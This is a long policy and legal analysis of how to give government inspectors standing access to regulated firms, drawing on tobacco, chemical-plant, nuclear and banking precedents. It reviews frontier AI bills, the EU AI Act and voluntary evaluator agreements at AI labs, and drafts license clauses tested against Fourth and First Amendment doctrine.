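The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009 required FDA authorization for new tobacco products but exempted any that were on the US market on February 15, 2007. A company can keep selling an exempt cigarette without showing the FDA anything about its effect on public health, while a competitor with a new and possibly less harmful product has to go through review. The exemption has no end date, but the FDA can still set standards that apply to old and new products alike.

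Tobacco products introduced after February 2007 could stay on sale if the manufacturer filed a report by March 22, 2011, claiming that they were substantially equivalent to an older product. Manufacturers filed more than 3,000 such reports. The FDA did not order any of these products off the market until February 2014, when it rejected four types of bidis, which are thin hand-rolled cigarettes.

The FDA had similar trouble after it extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016. It let existing products stay on sale and postponed the application deadline until a federal judge imposed one, which was eventually set for September 9, 2020. Companies submitted applications for more than six million products, and the FDA did not finish reviewing them within the year the judge had allowed.

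The 2009 law's exemption for old tobacco products did not cover the factories that made them. Every US tobacco manufacturer had to register its plants, and the FDA had to inspect each one at least every two years, whether its products were exempt, under review or authorized.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong | How to protect access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a benefit | Firms volunteer, so they have less reason to sue | Firms leave when the benefit loses its value | Choose a benefit that is hard to replace, and keep a right to inspect firms that leave |
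| Exempt existing firms | Nobody has to close, and the industry has less reason to oppose the law | The exemption becomes permanent and protects old firms from new ones | Exempt firms from approval but not from inspection |
| Set a deadline | Everyone knows when unlicensed operation must end | Applications arrive late or incomplete, and the agency postpones the date | Begin inspections before the deadline |
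| License provisionally | Firms can operate while the agency checks them | The agency approves firms without checking, or never decides | Make access a condition of the provisional license, and give the license an end date |

The best choice depends partly on how many decisions the agency has to make. The FDA developed backlogs because it had thousands of products to review. An agency licensing five companies could review them all in a year or two, if it licensed the companies rather than every version of every product. It would have little need for a permanent exemption, which would also excuse the companies it most wanted to inspect.

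A provisional license with a firm end date best suits an industry that is already operating. It avoids closing a company that customers depend on, and it gives inspectors time to learn how the company works before the agency decides. Attaching a benefit can make the license more attractive, but there are so few companies that even one refusing it would leave a large gap.

### When the law behind inspections expires

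Even a well-run inspection program ends if the law authorizing it expires. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. Plants with dangerous chemicals had to report them to the department, and plants it considered high-risk needed an approved security plan and had to admit inspectors. Congress authorized the program for only three years and then kept extending it.

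The program started slowly. In 2013 GAO estimated that the department might need another seven to nine years to review the security plans it had already received. The department later cleared most of that backlog, and by 2023 the program covered about 3,200 high-risk plants.

In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program again. Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension in the Senate without a debate, and the authority expired on July 28. Inspectors lost their right to enter plants, and the department could no longer require plants to report their chemicals or follow their security plans. It could still advise plants and visit those that invited it. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the program, although the chemical industry's main trade group wanted it back.

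An expiration date forces lawmakers to check whether a program is worth keeping, and it may win the votes needed to create it. But it also lets a single senator end inspections by delaying renewal until the program expires. The NRC's inspection power has no expiration date. If a drafter has to accept one, it should apply only to the agency's power to write new rules. Existing licenses, their access conditions and the power to enforce those conditions should continue until Congress votes to end them.

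### A timetable from enactment to the first resident inspector

The timetable below is for an industry of five companies, with ten inspectors and an existing agency to employ them. Creating a new agency would take longer.

| Time after enactment | What happens | What access inspectors have |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Companies may keep operating but must preserve their safety records. The agency starts borrowing and vetting staff. | Visits by consent or administrative warrant |
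| Day 30 | Each company reports its sites and names a senior officer responsible for access. | The same |
| Day 90 | The agency issues interim safety rules and details of offices, badges and records. | Standing access begins at every covered site |
| Day 120 | Applications are due. A company that has not applied must stop the licensed activity. | Standing access |
| Day 150 | The agency issues provisional licenses to companies with complete applications. Inspectors take site training. | Standing access, now also a license condition |
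| Day 180 | Each company has an office ready. | The first resident inspectors start work |
| Month 12 | The agency gives each company a list of what it must fix. | Residence |
| Month 24 | Provisional licenses end, and the agency grants or refuses full ones. | Residence under the full license |

Standing access does not begin until day 90 because a right of entry would be easy to challenge in court if there were no safety rules to check compliance against. The statute should contain the access duty and authorize the agency to issue the interim rules before taking public comments, since the rules alone could otherwise take a year or more.

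Six months is ambitious but realistic. The FDIC was insuring thousands of banks six and a half months after the law creating it was enacted. Vetting is the step most likely to run late, and the FBI's experience in 2003 suggests starting it on the first day and keeping the temporary staff until the work is done.

The statute also has to specify what happens if there is no decision by month 24. If the company caused the delay, it should not be able to expand until it supplies what is missing, and its license should end if it still hasn't done so six months later. If the agency caused the delay, the provisional license should continue for six months and the head of the agency should have to explain the delay to Congress. Resident inspectors should stay in either case, including while a company that has lost its license winds down its work.

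## What frontier AI bills, orders and agreements say about inspection

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to admit government inspectors. A House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set up regular inspections, but private assessors would conduct them. The government would license those assessors, but not the companies they assess.

Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements with those companies. Anthropic's agreement gives evaluators better day-to-day access than the bill would guarantee, but no law requires either company to keep its evaluators.

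### Licensing proposals from 2023 to 2025

Licensing AI developers once had industry support. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI efforts and be able to revoke licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. License holders would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The body could audit companies seeking licenses, but the framework did not specify whether audits would continue after licensing.

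*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) considered licenses for frontier models, outside scrutiny, and enforcement powers for a supervisory agency. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed two approvals, one before a very large training run and another before release. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote a model bill in 2024 that would have required permits for the riskiest systems, but no member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

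A regulator that approves each model has the most influence just before training or release. Licensing the company suits daily access better, because the company needs the license every day, not only at those points.

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which dropped the idea of a license. A company could not deploy an advanced model without taking part in an Energy Department testing program. It would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request, and the penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. The bill would give the government a strong way to obtain models for testing, but it would not send inspectors to the company, so officials might learn what a model can do without seeing how staff guard it.

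In state legislatures, too, the strictest AI bills failed to gain support, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules through June 2026 by the research group CSIS.

### What assessors could see under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan proposed revisions in November, so drafters borrowing from the July text should check it against them.

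The bill applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places more duties on bigger companies:

| Company | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year |
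| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed assessor |

Registration works much as it does under New York's law, but the fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The bill does not let officials reject a registration on safety grounds, so registration is not a license like a reactor operator's.

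The licensed assessor is an independent verification organization (IVO). The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the IVO also judges whether that framework is good enough. The IVO must report at least every six months, and its work includes models the company uses only internally.

Under section 5(e), a very large developer must give its IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. The information must be reasonably necessary for the IVO's assessments and ongoing monitoring. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, describes this access more broadly, as available "at any time". The bill uses those words only for the government's power to order an extra assessment, for example after a safety incident.

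An IVO would therefore have to ask for Monday's safety log, and "timely" could mean an hour or a week, whereas the NRC's rule lets an inspector walk in and read a plant's log. The IVO has a continuing right to request information without waiting for an accident or proving suspicion, which is close to standing access. But the bill does not require an office, a badge, a login or any time on site, so an IVO could do most of its work by video call.

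### Redactions, delays and fines

An IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot edit or withhold the government's copy. The developer has 14 days to answer the IVO's recommendations and must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. Officials who think a redaction is too broad can ask the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates, to review it. The public cannot ask for a review, and the bill exempts the report from freedom of information requests.

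The developer's security rules can still make an assessor's work harder. The developer may restrict an annual auditor's note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Its rules for an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. If the rules materially limit access, the IVO must describe the limit in its report. This reporting requirement discourages excessive secrecy, but the report may come months after the developer limits access.

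A developer that refuses an IVO access faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance. State attorneys general can also sue if they have signed up to receive the reports. A year-long refusal would cost at most $365 million, or about 0.7% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, and the company would keep its right to operate.

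The bill penalizes refusing an IVO more clearly than refusing the government. Section 5(n) gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to the unredacted report and supporting materials on request. But the list of violations that carry the daily fine omits that subsection and the duty to keep the materials for five years, while including a subsection that merely lets state attorneys general sign up for reports. This looks like a cross-referencing mistake. The Attorney General could still seek a court order, but a drafter should add both missing duties to the list.

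### Who chooses and pays the IVO

Private assessors can pay more than the government, keep working through a shutdown and compete to develop better methods. But the developer chooses the IVO and would presumably pay it. The July text does not stop a developer from replacing a critical IVO with a friendlier one, much as Countrywide moved to a supervisor it considered less intrusive.

The bill has some protections against this. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules and must revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An IVO can keep its license in that case if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out, which gives it a good reason to report problems. But the bill also makes IVOs immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be the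 main penalty for careless work.

The bill bans making the annual auditor's payment depend on the audit's results, but it does not expressly extend that ban to the IVO. A drafter could extend the ban to IVOs and require the government's consent before a developer changes its IVO.

With so few developers, a private market for assessors may not be worth creating. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different framework that also relies on private assessors. It counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

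An Under Secretary who opposed the program could also postpone the duty to hire an IVO indefinitely by not licensing any, because the duty begins no sooner than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client.

Even a willing official might lack the staff. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism, and the bill's text supports it. The bill requires the Secretary of Commerce to appoint the Under Secretary but provides no staff or budget. It limits registration fees to the cost of registration, so the fees could not pay for overseeing IVOs.

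### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. To do so, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to harm such as a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

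In urgent cases, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without warning the company first. The order would take effect when the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. The penalty for a violation could reach $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately violated the order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

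These orders would let the government act quickly on a dangerous model, and narrow orders could leave most customers unaffected. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

But refusing an assessor is not grounds for an emergency order. If a developer denied its IVO access to the systems that run a new model, the Secretary would still need evidence that the model was dangerous to issue one, and that evidence might be in those systems. The FDIC faced the same problem at Washington Mutual. Drug law avoids it by penalizing the refusal itself. A similar clause could stop a developer from expanding its use of a model until the IVO had access.

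### Other proposals in Congress

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on November 19, 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, but do not mention the embedded government evaluators that Hashim and colleagues reported in the draft. Representative Celeste Maloy describes "an outside set of eyes" checking companies' work. Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so evaluators' rights of entry could still change.

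The Secure AI Act (S. 5061) would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models but would not require them to hold a license. The agency has the technical skill to test a model for dangerous hacking ability. But it is an intelligence agency, so the public might learn little about what it finds. Access to a model does not let officials read a company's logs or interview its staff.

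By contrast, the pre-release approval in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would be a license under the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition. A company would also be most eager to cooperate just before a launch.

A required evaluation is weaker when the evaluator has no power of approval. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and a developer may go ahead if the office misses its deadline. Understaffing would therefore make the office less of an obstacle to developers, whereas it would cause an agency with a power of approval to delay releases.

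Another proposal is an AI body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that most US securities brokers must join to deal with the public. FINRA's staff can demand testimony and inspect a member's records. If a member doesn't comply, FINRA can suspend it after 21 days' notice. FINRA automatically expels a suspended member that takes no action to lift the suspension within three months of the notice.

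Compulsory membership therefore works much like a license, and a similar body for AI companies could give its inspectors a strong right of access. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and a body with about five would find it harder to expel one. A government agency would need to oversee the AI body closely, as the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA.

### The executive order and unofficial licensing

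Like the government's early access to models, the cybersecurity work under Executive Order 14409 relies on cooperation. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, agencies must set up a clearinghouse for software flaws in "voluntary collaboration" with developers and infrastructure operators. A developer can decline or stop without violating the order.

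The order did not include the export controls and requests that the Center for American Progress calls de facto licensing. A company that has seen officials hold back a competitor's model may still not feel free to refuse early access. Such pressure can work, but a license would at least specify the company's obligations and let it appeal.

Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were questioning the White House in October 2026 about an AI framework it had still not published. Outsiders cannot judge who may delay a release under the framework, or for how long, without seeing its terms.

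The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of pressure by making emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction based substantially on such a risk. But officials could try to avoid this limit by justifying an export control on the grounds of foreign policy or competition with China.

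### State laws and the fight over preemption

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. The law creates no license and no right of inspection. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

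The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas. The ban expressly covers laws that require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, or to give outside auditors access to it. State examiners are also kept out of national banks, but federal examiners have broad access to those banks. The bill would rely instead on private assessors whom the developers choose.

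The SAFE AI Act's sponsors take the opposite position. Jacobs called their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could still adopt its own license and inspections.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act does not license developers, but it gives the European Commission a firmer right to examine models than any US law does. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts, if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

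The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, about four times the most it could be fined for a year of refusal under the FRONTIER Act. The Commission sets the deadline for access, and the developer can challenge a fine in the EU's top court.

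Article 92 gives officials access for a particular evaluation. It does not give them a continuing right to read logs, and it does not mention entering premises. Article 75 gives the Commission's AI Office broader powers when one company makes both the model and the product built on it. The Office then has the powers of a product safety regulator over that product, which can include unannounced visits. Neither article provides for an inspector who works at the company every day.

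### Access by agreement

Embedded assessors, who get employee-like access to an AI company by agreement, already do some of what resident inspectors would do. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

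The comparison with bank examiners fairly describes the daily work. Someone with employee-like access can notice things that nobody thought to request, which an IVO relying on requests might miss. But a bank that sends its examiners away breaks the law and can lose its charter, whereas Anthropic would face bad publicity and whatever consequences its contract provides if it ended METR's access.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four assessors makes it less likely that a problem one of them misses will go unnoticed, but the agreed scopes could still leave a dangerous project outside all four assessments. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO ask for anything reasonably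 necessary to its assessment.

The White House accord covers more companies but is less specific about access. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start before they know what to check. The published deadlines do not specify what an auditor may see, who may redact a report or whether a company may dismiss its auditor.

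In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups urged Senate leaders to make audits mandatory and independent. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". That is true of their legal force, but a voluntary agreement got METR's staff inside Anthropic while the bills were still in Congress. A statute could build on such agreements by requiring companies to maintain the access they already give.

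### Government inspectors on site

No US law or executive order puts government inspectors permanently inside an AI developer, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor the EU's AI Act would do so. Apart from the SAFE AI Act as Hashim and colleagues described it, the clearest proposal is a short policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). It calls for a dedicated team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models, citing bank and nuclear oversight as examples. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models during development.

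The paper also compares the examiners to staff of the Defense Contract Management Agency, whom the Pentagon stations in weapons factories. The Pentagon can require a contractor to admit them because it is buying the weapons. The same condition would work for AI companies that want defense contracts, but a company could avoid it by giving up the contracts.

The proposal limits the examiners to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions. It would also have federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with safeguards for each, so the examiners would have specific rules to check. But the paper does not include a license, a penalty for turning the examiners away or a minimum number of examiners, so Congress would have to add these to make access enforceable.

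The table compares the main texts and agreements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Text or agreement | License? | Who inspects | Standing access? | Cost of refusal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Yes, for developers | Independent oversight body | Not specified | Not specified | Outline from 2023 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | No, but developers must join a testing program | Energy Department | No, materials on request | At least $1 million a day | Introduced in 2025 |
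| FRONTIER Act | Only for IVOs | Private IVOs | Nearly, but the IVO must ask | Up to $1 million a day | Introduced in July 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | None announced | Government evaluators, in the draft that Hashim and colleagues described | Not settled | Civil penalties for violations | Outline |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | No | Federal examiners on site | Yes | Not specified | Policy paper |
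| Executive Order 14409 | No | Federal agencies | No | None under the order | In force |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody | No | Not applicable | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–92 | No | European Commission or its experts | No, for each evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | In force |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Six METR staff | In practice, but not by law | No legal penalty beyond any contract | Under way |
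| OpenAI's assessors | No | Four outside organizations | Within an agreed scope, but not by law | No legal penalty beyond any contract | Agreements announced |
| White House accord | No | Auditors the companies hire | Not specified | No legal penalty | Auditors due by December 31 |

The bills will expire if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors could then correct the FRONTIER Act's list of penalties and decide whether the SAFE AI Act's evaluators will have a legal right to stay.

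## Drafting a frontier AI license with standing access, and testing it in law

None of the current bills combines a license for AI developers, resident government inspectors, and a penalty for refusing them access. The draft below combines all three and puts the access terms in the statute itself.

In 1954 Congress could give the nuclear regulator a general power to inspect and leave details such as inspectors' offices and badges to the agency. Doing the same for frontier AI would be riskier, because the Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of major economic or political importance, and courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models, so Congress would have to act.

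### The access clauses

In these clauses, "the agency" is whichever federal body Congress chooses.

**1. Who needs a license**

> A company that has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, counting its affiliates, needs a license to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or to run or release a model it trained that way. The requirement covers work in the United States and models offered here. Nobody needs a license to publish research.

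The figures come from the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The draft omits that bill's revenue test because a company could train a dangerous model before selling anything.

**2. Entry**

> Once an inspector shows identification, the company must immediately give the inspector the same access as the employees who do the licensed work. The inspector must follow the same security rules. The company may require up to five working days of training before an inspector goes unescorted. Nobody may warn staff that an inspector is coming.

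This is the reactor rule, except that it names the employees whose access counts and limits the training period.

**3. What inspectors may examine**

> Inspectors may examine the places where staff train, test, run or secure licensed models, the systems that control that work, and the logs, test results and incident reports that the safety rules require. Inspectors may also question staff in private. They may not examine pay, prices or legal advice, and they need a warrant to read conversations that identify a customer.

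The private interviews come from nuclear rules, and the list of exclusions follows the one in drug law.

**4. Hours**

> The agency must keep at least two inspectors at each company's main site every working day, and visit every other licensed site at least four times a year. Inspectors may also enter whenever licensed work is under way.

The first number matches current practice at reactors, and the second matches the law on underground mines. Inspectors could enter a data center at any hour because training runs continue overnight. This would avoid the gap in the FAA's inspections of Boeing, which took place mainly during weekday day shifts.

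**5. Who may inspect**

> Only federal employees whom the agency has vetted and named may inspect. They may not own shares in a license holder, or work for one within a year of leaving the agency. They may not use an inspection to gather evidence for a criminal case. The government may add escorted inspectors under an international agreement.

The one-year wait comes from banking, and the last sentence comes from nuclear safeguards. The limit on criminal evidence addresses cases like the one about the Michigan pub.

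**6. Confidentiality**

Model weights and other highly sensitive records stay on the company's premises, and inspectors read them on company equipment. The agency may use trade secrets only to enforce the license. If an inspector leaks a trade secret, the government compensates the company.

US rules for international nuclear inspectors already let operators keep sensitive records on site. The compensation follows the chemical weapons act.

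**7. Records held elsewhere**

> The company must obtain the same access from its affiliates, cloud providers and contractors in every country. If a contract or foreign law prevents inspectors from seeing a required record for more than 30 days, the company may not start a larger training run until they have seen it.

The FAA's supplier clause provides the first sentence. The second is a milder version of the Federal Reserve's condition for foreign banks.

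**8. Objections**

> A company that objects to showing a record must give a sealed copy to an independent hearing officer within four hours, and show the inspector everything else. The officer must rule within two working days. The company owes no penalty while it waits, and either side may appeal to a federal court.

No existing regime works quite like this. This arrangement gives the company the neutral review that the Supreme Court required in *Patel*, but an objection to one file does not block access to the whole site.

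**9. Refusal**

> Inspectors may not force their way in. If a company delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection, then 24 hours after written notice it must pause the training run or other activity concerned until it complies or files a sealed copy. The agency may waive the pause for a service that the public depends on. The company owes up to 5% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of refusal. After seven days it may not start another training run, and after 30 days the agency may begin revoking its license.

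The four verbs come from drug law, the fine from the EU's Digital Services Act, and the limit on new runs from the caps on Boeing and Wells Fargo.

**10. Fallback**

> If a court rules that these inspections require a warrant, a magistrate judge may issue an administrative warrant by phone or video. The agency must show that the law covers the site and that the visit follows a published schedule. The rest of the Act stays in force.

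The chemical weapons act has a similar warrant procedure for routine inspections.

### Whether frontier AI would count as closely regulated

A developer that challenged the draft would probably start with the Fourth Amendment. Google, which would need this license, filed a brief in *Patel* arguing that hotels were not closely regulated and that a judge should generally review such searches beforehand.

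**History** weighs against the license. Officials have never routinely inspected AI developers without a warrant, and California's frontier AI law took effect only in January 2026. The Supreme Court's remark about nuclear power in *Dewey* helps the case for the license, since it suggests that a dangerous new industry does not need a long history of regulation. But the industry must be new when regulation begins. In the kennel case, Judge Vratil asked whether boarding kennels were new in 1991, when Kansas started to regulate them, rather than whether they had grown recently. Congress would therefore have a stronger argument if it acted soon than if it waited decades.

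Courts disagree about how much history is enough. New York City requires for-hire car companies to report the time and place of every trip, and the company Wheely sued to stop the requirement. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected its Fourth Amendment claim in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). She treated a reporting requirement that began around 2015 as longstanding.

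Wheely appealed, with support from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business lobby. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the exception requires something like hundreds of years of close government control. It concedes in a footnote that less may be enough where the need is especially urgent, as with guns, so AI developers would have trouble using the brief against a law aimed at catastrophic risks.

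**Existing regulation** also weighs against the license, because state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. The statute can change this by adding detailed rules on securing weights, testing models and keeping logs. These rules should be specific to frontier AI, to avoid the objection the Chamber raised in the Wheely case that McMahon had counted requirements many other businesses also face, such as fingerprinting and pay rules.

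**Comparable laws** are scarce. No state gives inspectors a right to enter an AI developer, and the provision that lets the European Commission evaluate models does not mention entering premises. In the earlier kennel appeal, Judge Hartz looked for similar inspections under federal law or in the great majority of states. A federal license would partly serve as its own precedent, but a court may find that reasoning circular. Congress could let states adopt their own inspections, which would strengthen this factor over time. The FRONTIER Act would instead bar states from giving outside auditors access.

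The best argument for the license is the danger of frontier AI. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could lead to far more deaths than a badly run junkyard or mine. The kennel rulings also gave weight to pet owners' own interest in checking on their animals, whereas an AI developer's customers have less reason to check for harms that would fall mostly on strangers.

The developer would reply that most people use AI to write emails and code, which is no more dangerous than staying in a hotel. Congress should therefore limit the license to the most capable models and hold hearings on what those models can do. Mark and Scher expect some courts to consider loss of human control over AI too abstract, so Congress's findings should start with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The safety incidents that led the FTC to demand documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 would be useful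 evidence.

With good findings, the draft would have a reasonable chance in courts that give danger the most weight, but it would be vulnerable before a judge who insisted on a long history of regulation. The Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* argues that lower courts have stretched a narrow exception. If that is right, the license might do better in those courts than in the Supreme Court.

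### Applying the Burger criteria

Even if frontier AI is closely regulated, the inspections must meet the three criteria from *Burger*.

The government's interest should be easy to establish, because preventing mass deaths is at least as important as preventing car theft. Congress would still need evidence that the licensed companies contribute significantly to the risk and that the safety rules would reduce it.

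Necessity is the hardest of the three to prove. The Chamber argues that New York could require car companies to keep their trip records, and could then subpoena those records after a complaint. An AI developer could propose the same for training logs. It might also offer to store the logs so that nobody could alter them, in which case a later warrant would produce the same evidence as an immediate visit.

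The government has two good answers. First, a log that nobody can alter still leaves out whatever the company never recorded, such as an undeclared training run. Second, a run can finish and staff can start using the model before a subpoena produces anything. These answers work only if inspectors read logs promptly. The Chamber pointed out that car companies may send trip data a month or more after a ride, which makes it hard for the city to claim urgency.

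A developer could also note that some companies already admit outside assessors voluntarily. Kansas had never used its power to seek warrants for routine kennel inspections, and the absence of refusals did not help its case. Congress should therefore record that companies can end the existing agreements, and list what those agreements exclude.

The draft comes closer to meeting the requirement that a statute substitute for a warrant, because it specifies the sites, the number of inspectors and the records they may examine. The Chamber argues that perpetual access to every record resembles the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish. McMahon reached the opposite conclusion about trip data because the rules fixed in advance what companies had to report, which limited officials' discretion. Resident inspectors would have more discretion because they would choose which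 logs to open. The agency could reduce this problem by recording every file an inspector opens and the safety rule it relates to, and letting the company see that record.

Courts still accept some warrantless inspections of licensed businesses. In June 2026 a New York appeals court let officials resume them at hemp stores, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches* (2026). The court reversed a temporary order blocking the inspections, so the stores could still win the case.

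### If the exception fails

If frontier AI is not closely regulated, the agency would need either a warrant or a review before it penalizes a company.

McMahon held that New York's rules were lawful in any case because a company could challenge them in state court before paying a penalty. The Chamber's most persuasive argument is that this reasoning is circular, since if the right to sue makes a search lawful, every such suit must fail. Clause 8 avoids the problem because the hearing officer reviews one demand for one record and can narrow or reject it.

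Hearings would suit occasional disputes, but a company could object to every log every morning. The officer should be able to apply an earlier ruling to later logs of the same kind and charge the company for repeated baseless objections.

Warrants would support periodic visits better than daily ones. Congress could authorize a single warrant for a month of visits to a named site, although a court might consider that too broad. The agency could not use these warrants for other purposes. In May 2025, a federal court in Texas refused an administrative warrant for a workplace immigration raid and required the stronger showing needed for a criminal warrant (Inside Privacy, *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*).

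### Whether the license restrains speech

A developer could argue that requiring permission to train or release a model violates the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech.

Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organizations, think First Amendment protection depends on the part of the model. Training algorithms are probably protected because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. Weights are probably not protected, because they are numbers that instruct a machine and nobody reads them to learn an idea. Text that a person produces with a model is probably protected as that person's speech.

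Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein*, a case about an encryption program called Snuffle. The government had classed the program as a weapon, so its author, Daniel Bernstein, needed a license to publish the code abroad. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the license requirement was an unlawful restraint on speech. Mark and Scher read the ruling as denying protection to object code, the form a machine runs, and compare model weights to object code. But the panel left that question open, and the court later withdrew the opinion, so the case gives their view of weights little support.

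If training or releasing a model is speech, the license is an administrative prior restraint. Mark and Scher find that courts can uphold such a scheme if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, and court review, and if it requires the government to justify a refusal. Congress could add all four to the draft. The last would be a real concession, because in nuclear licensing the company has to prove that its reactor will be safe. Prompt decisions matter less if companies hold provisional licenses while they wait.

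Courts are more lenient toward rules that don't depend on what a speaker says. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a requirement that the sellers of an automated trading program register with a regulator, because customers followed the program's instructions mechanically. A rule on securing model weights would be similar. A rule against models that explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to defend because it concerns the content of text, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

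Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even peaceful training for foreign terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. The case helps the government argue that it can act before a disaster. But the case concerned help to specific groups the government had listed, and a company that releases a model to everyone has not chosen to help any of them.

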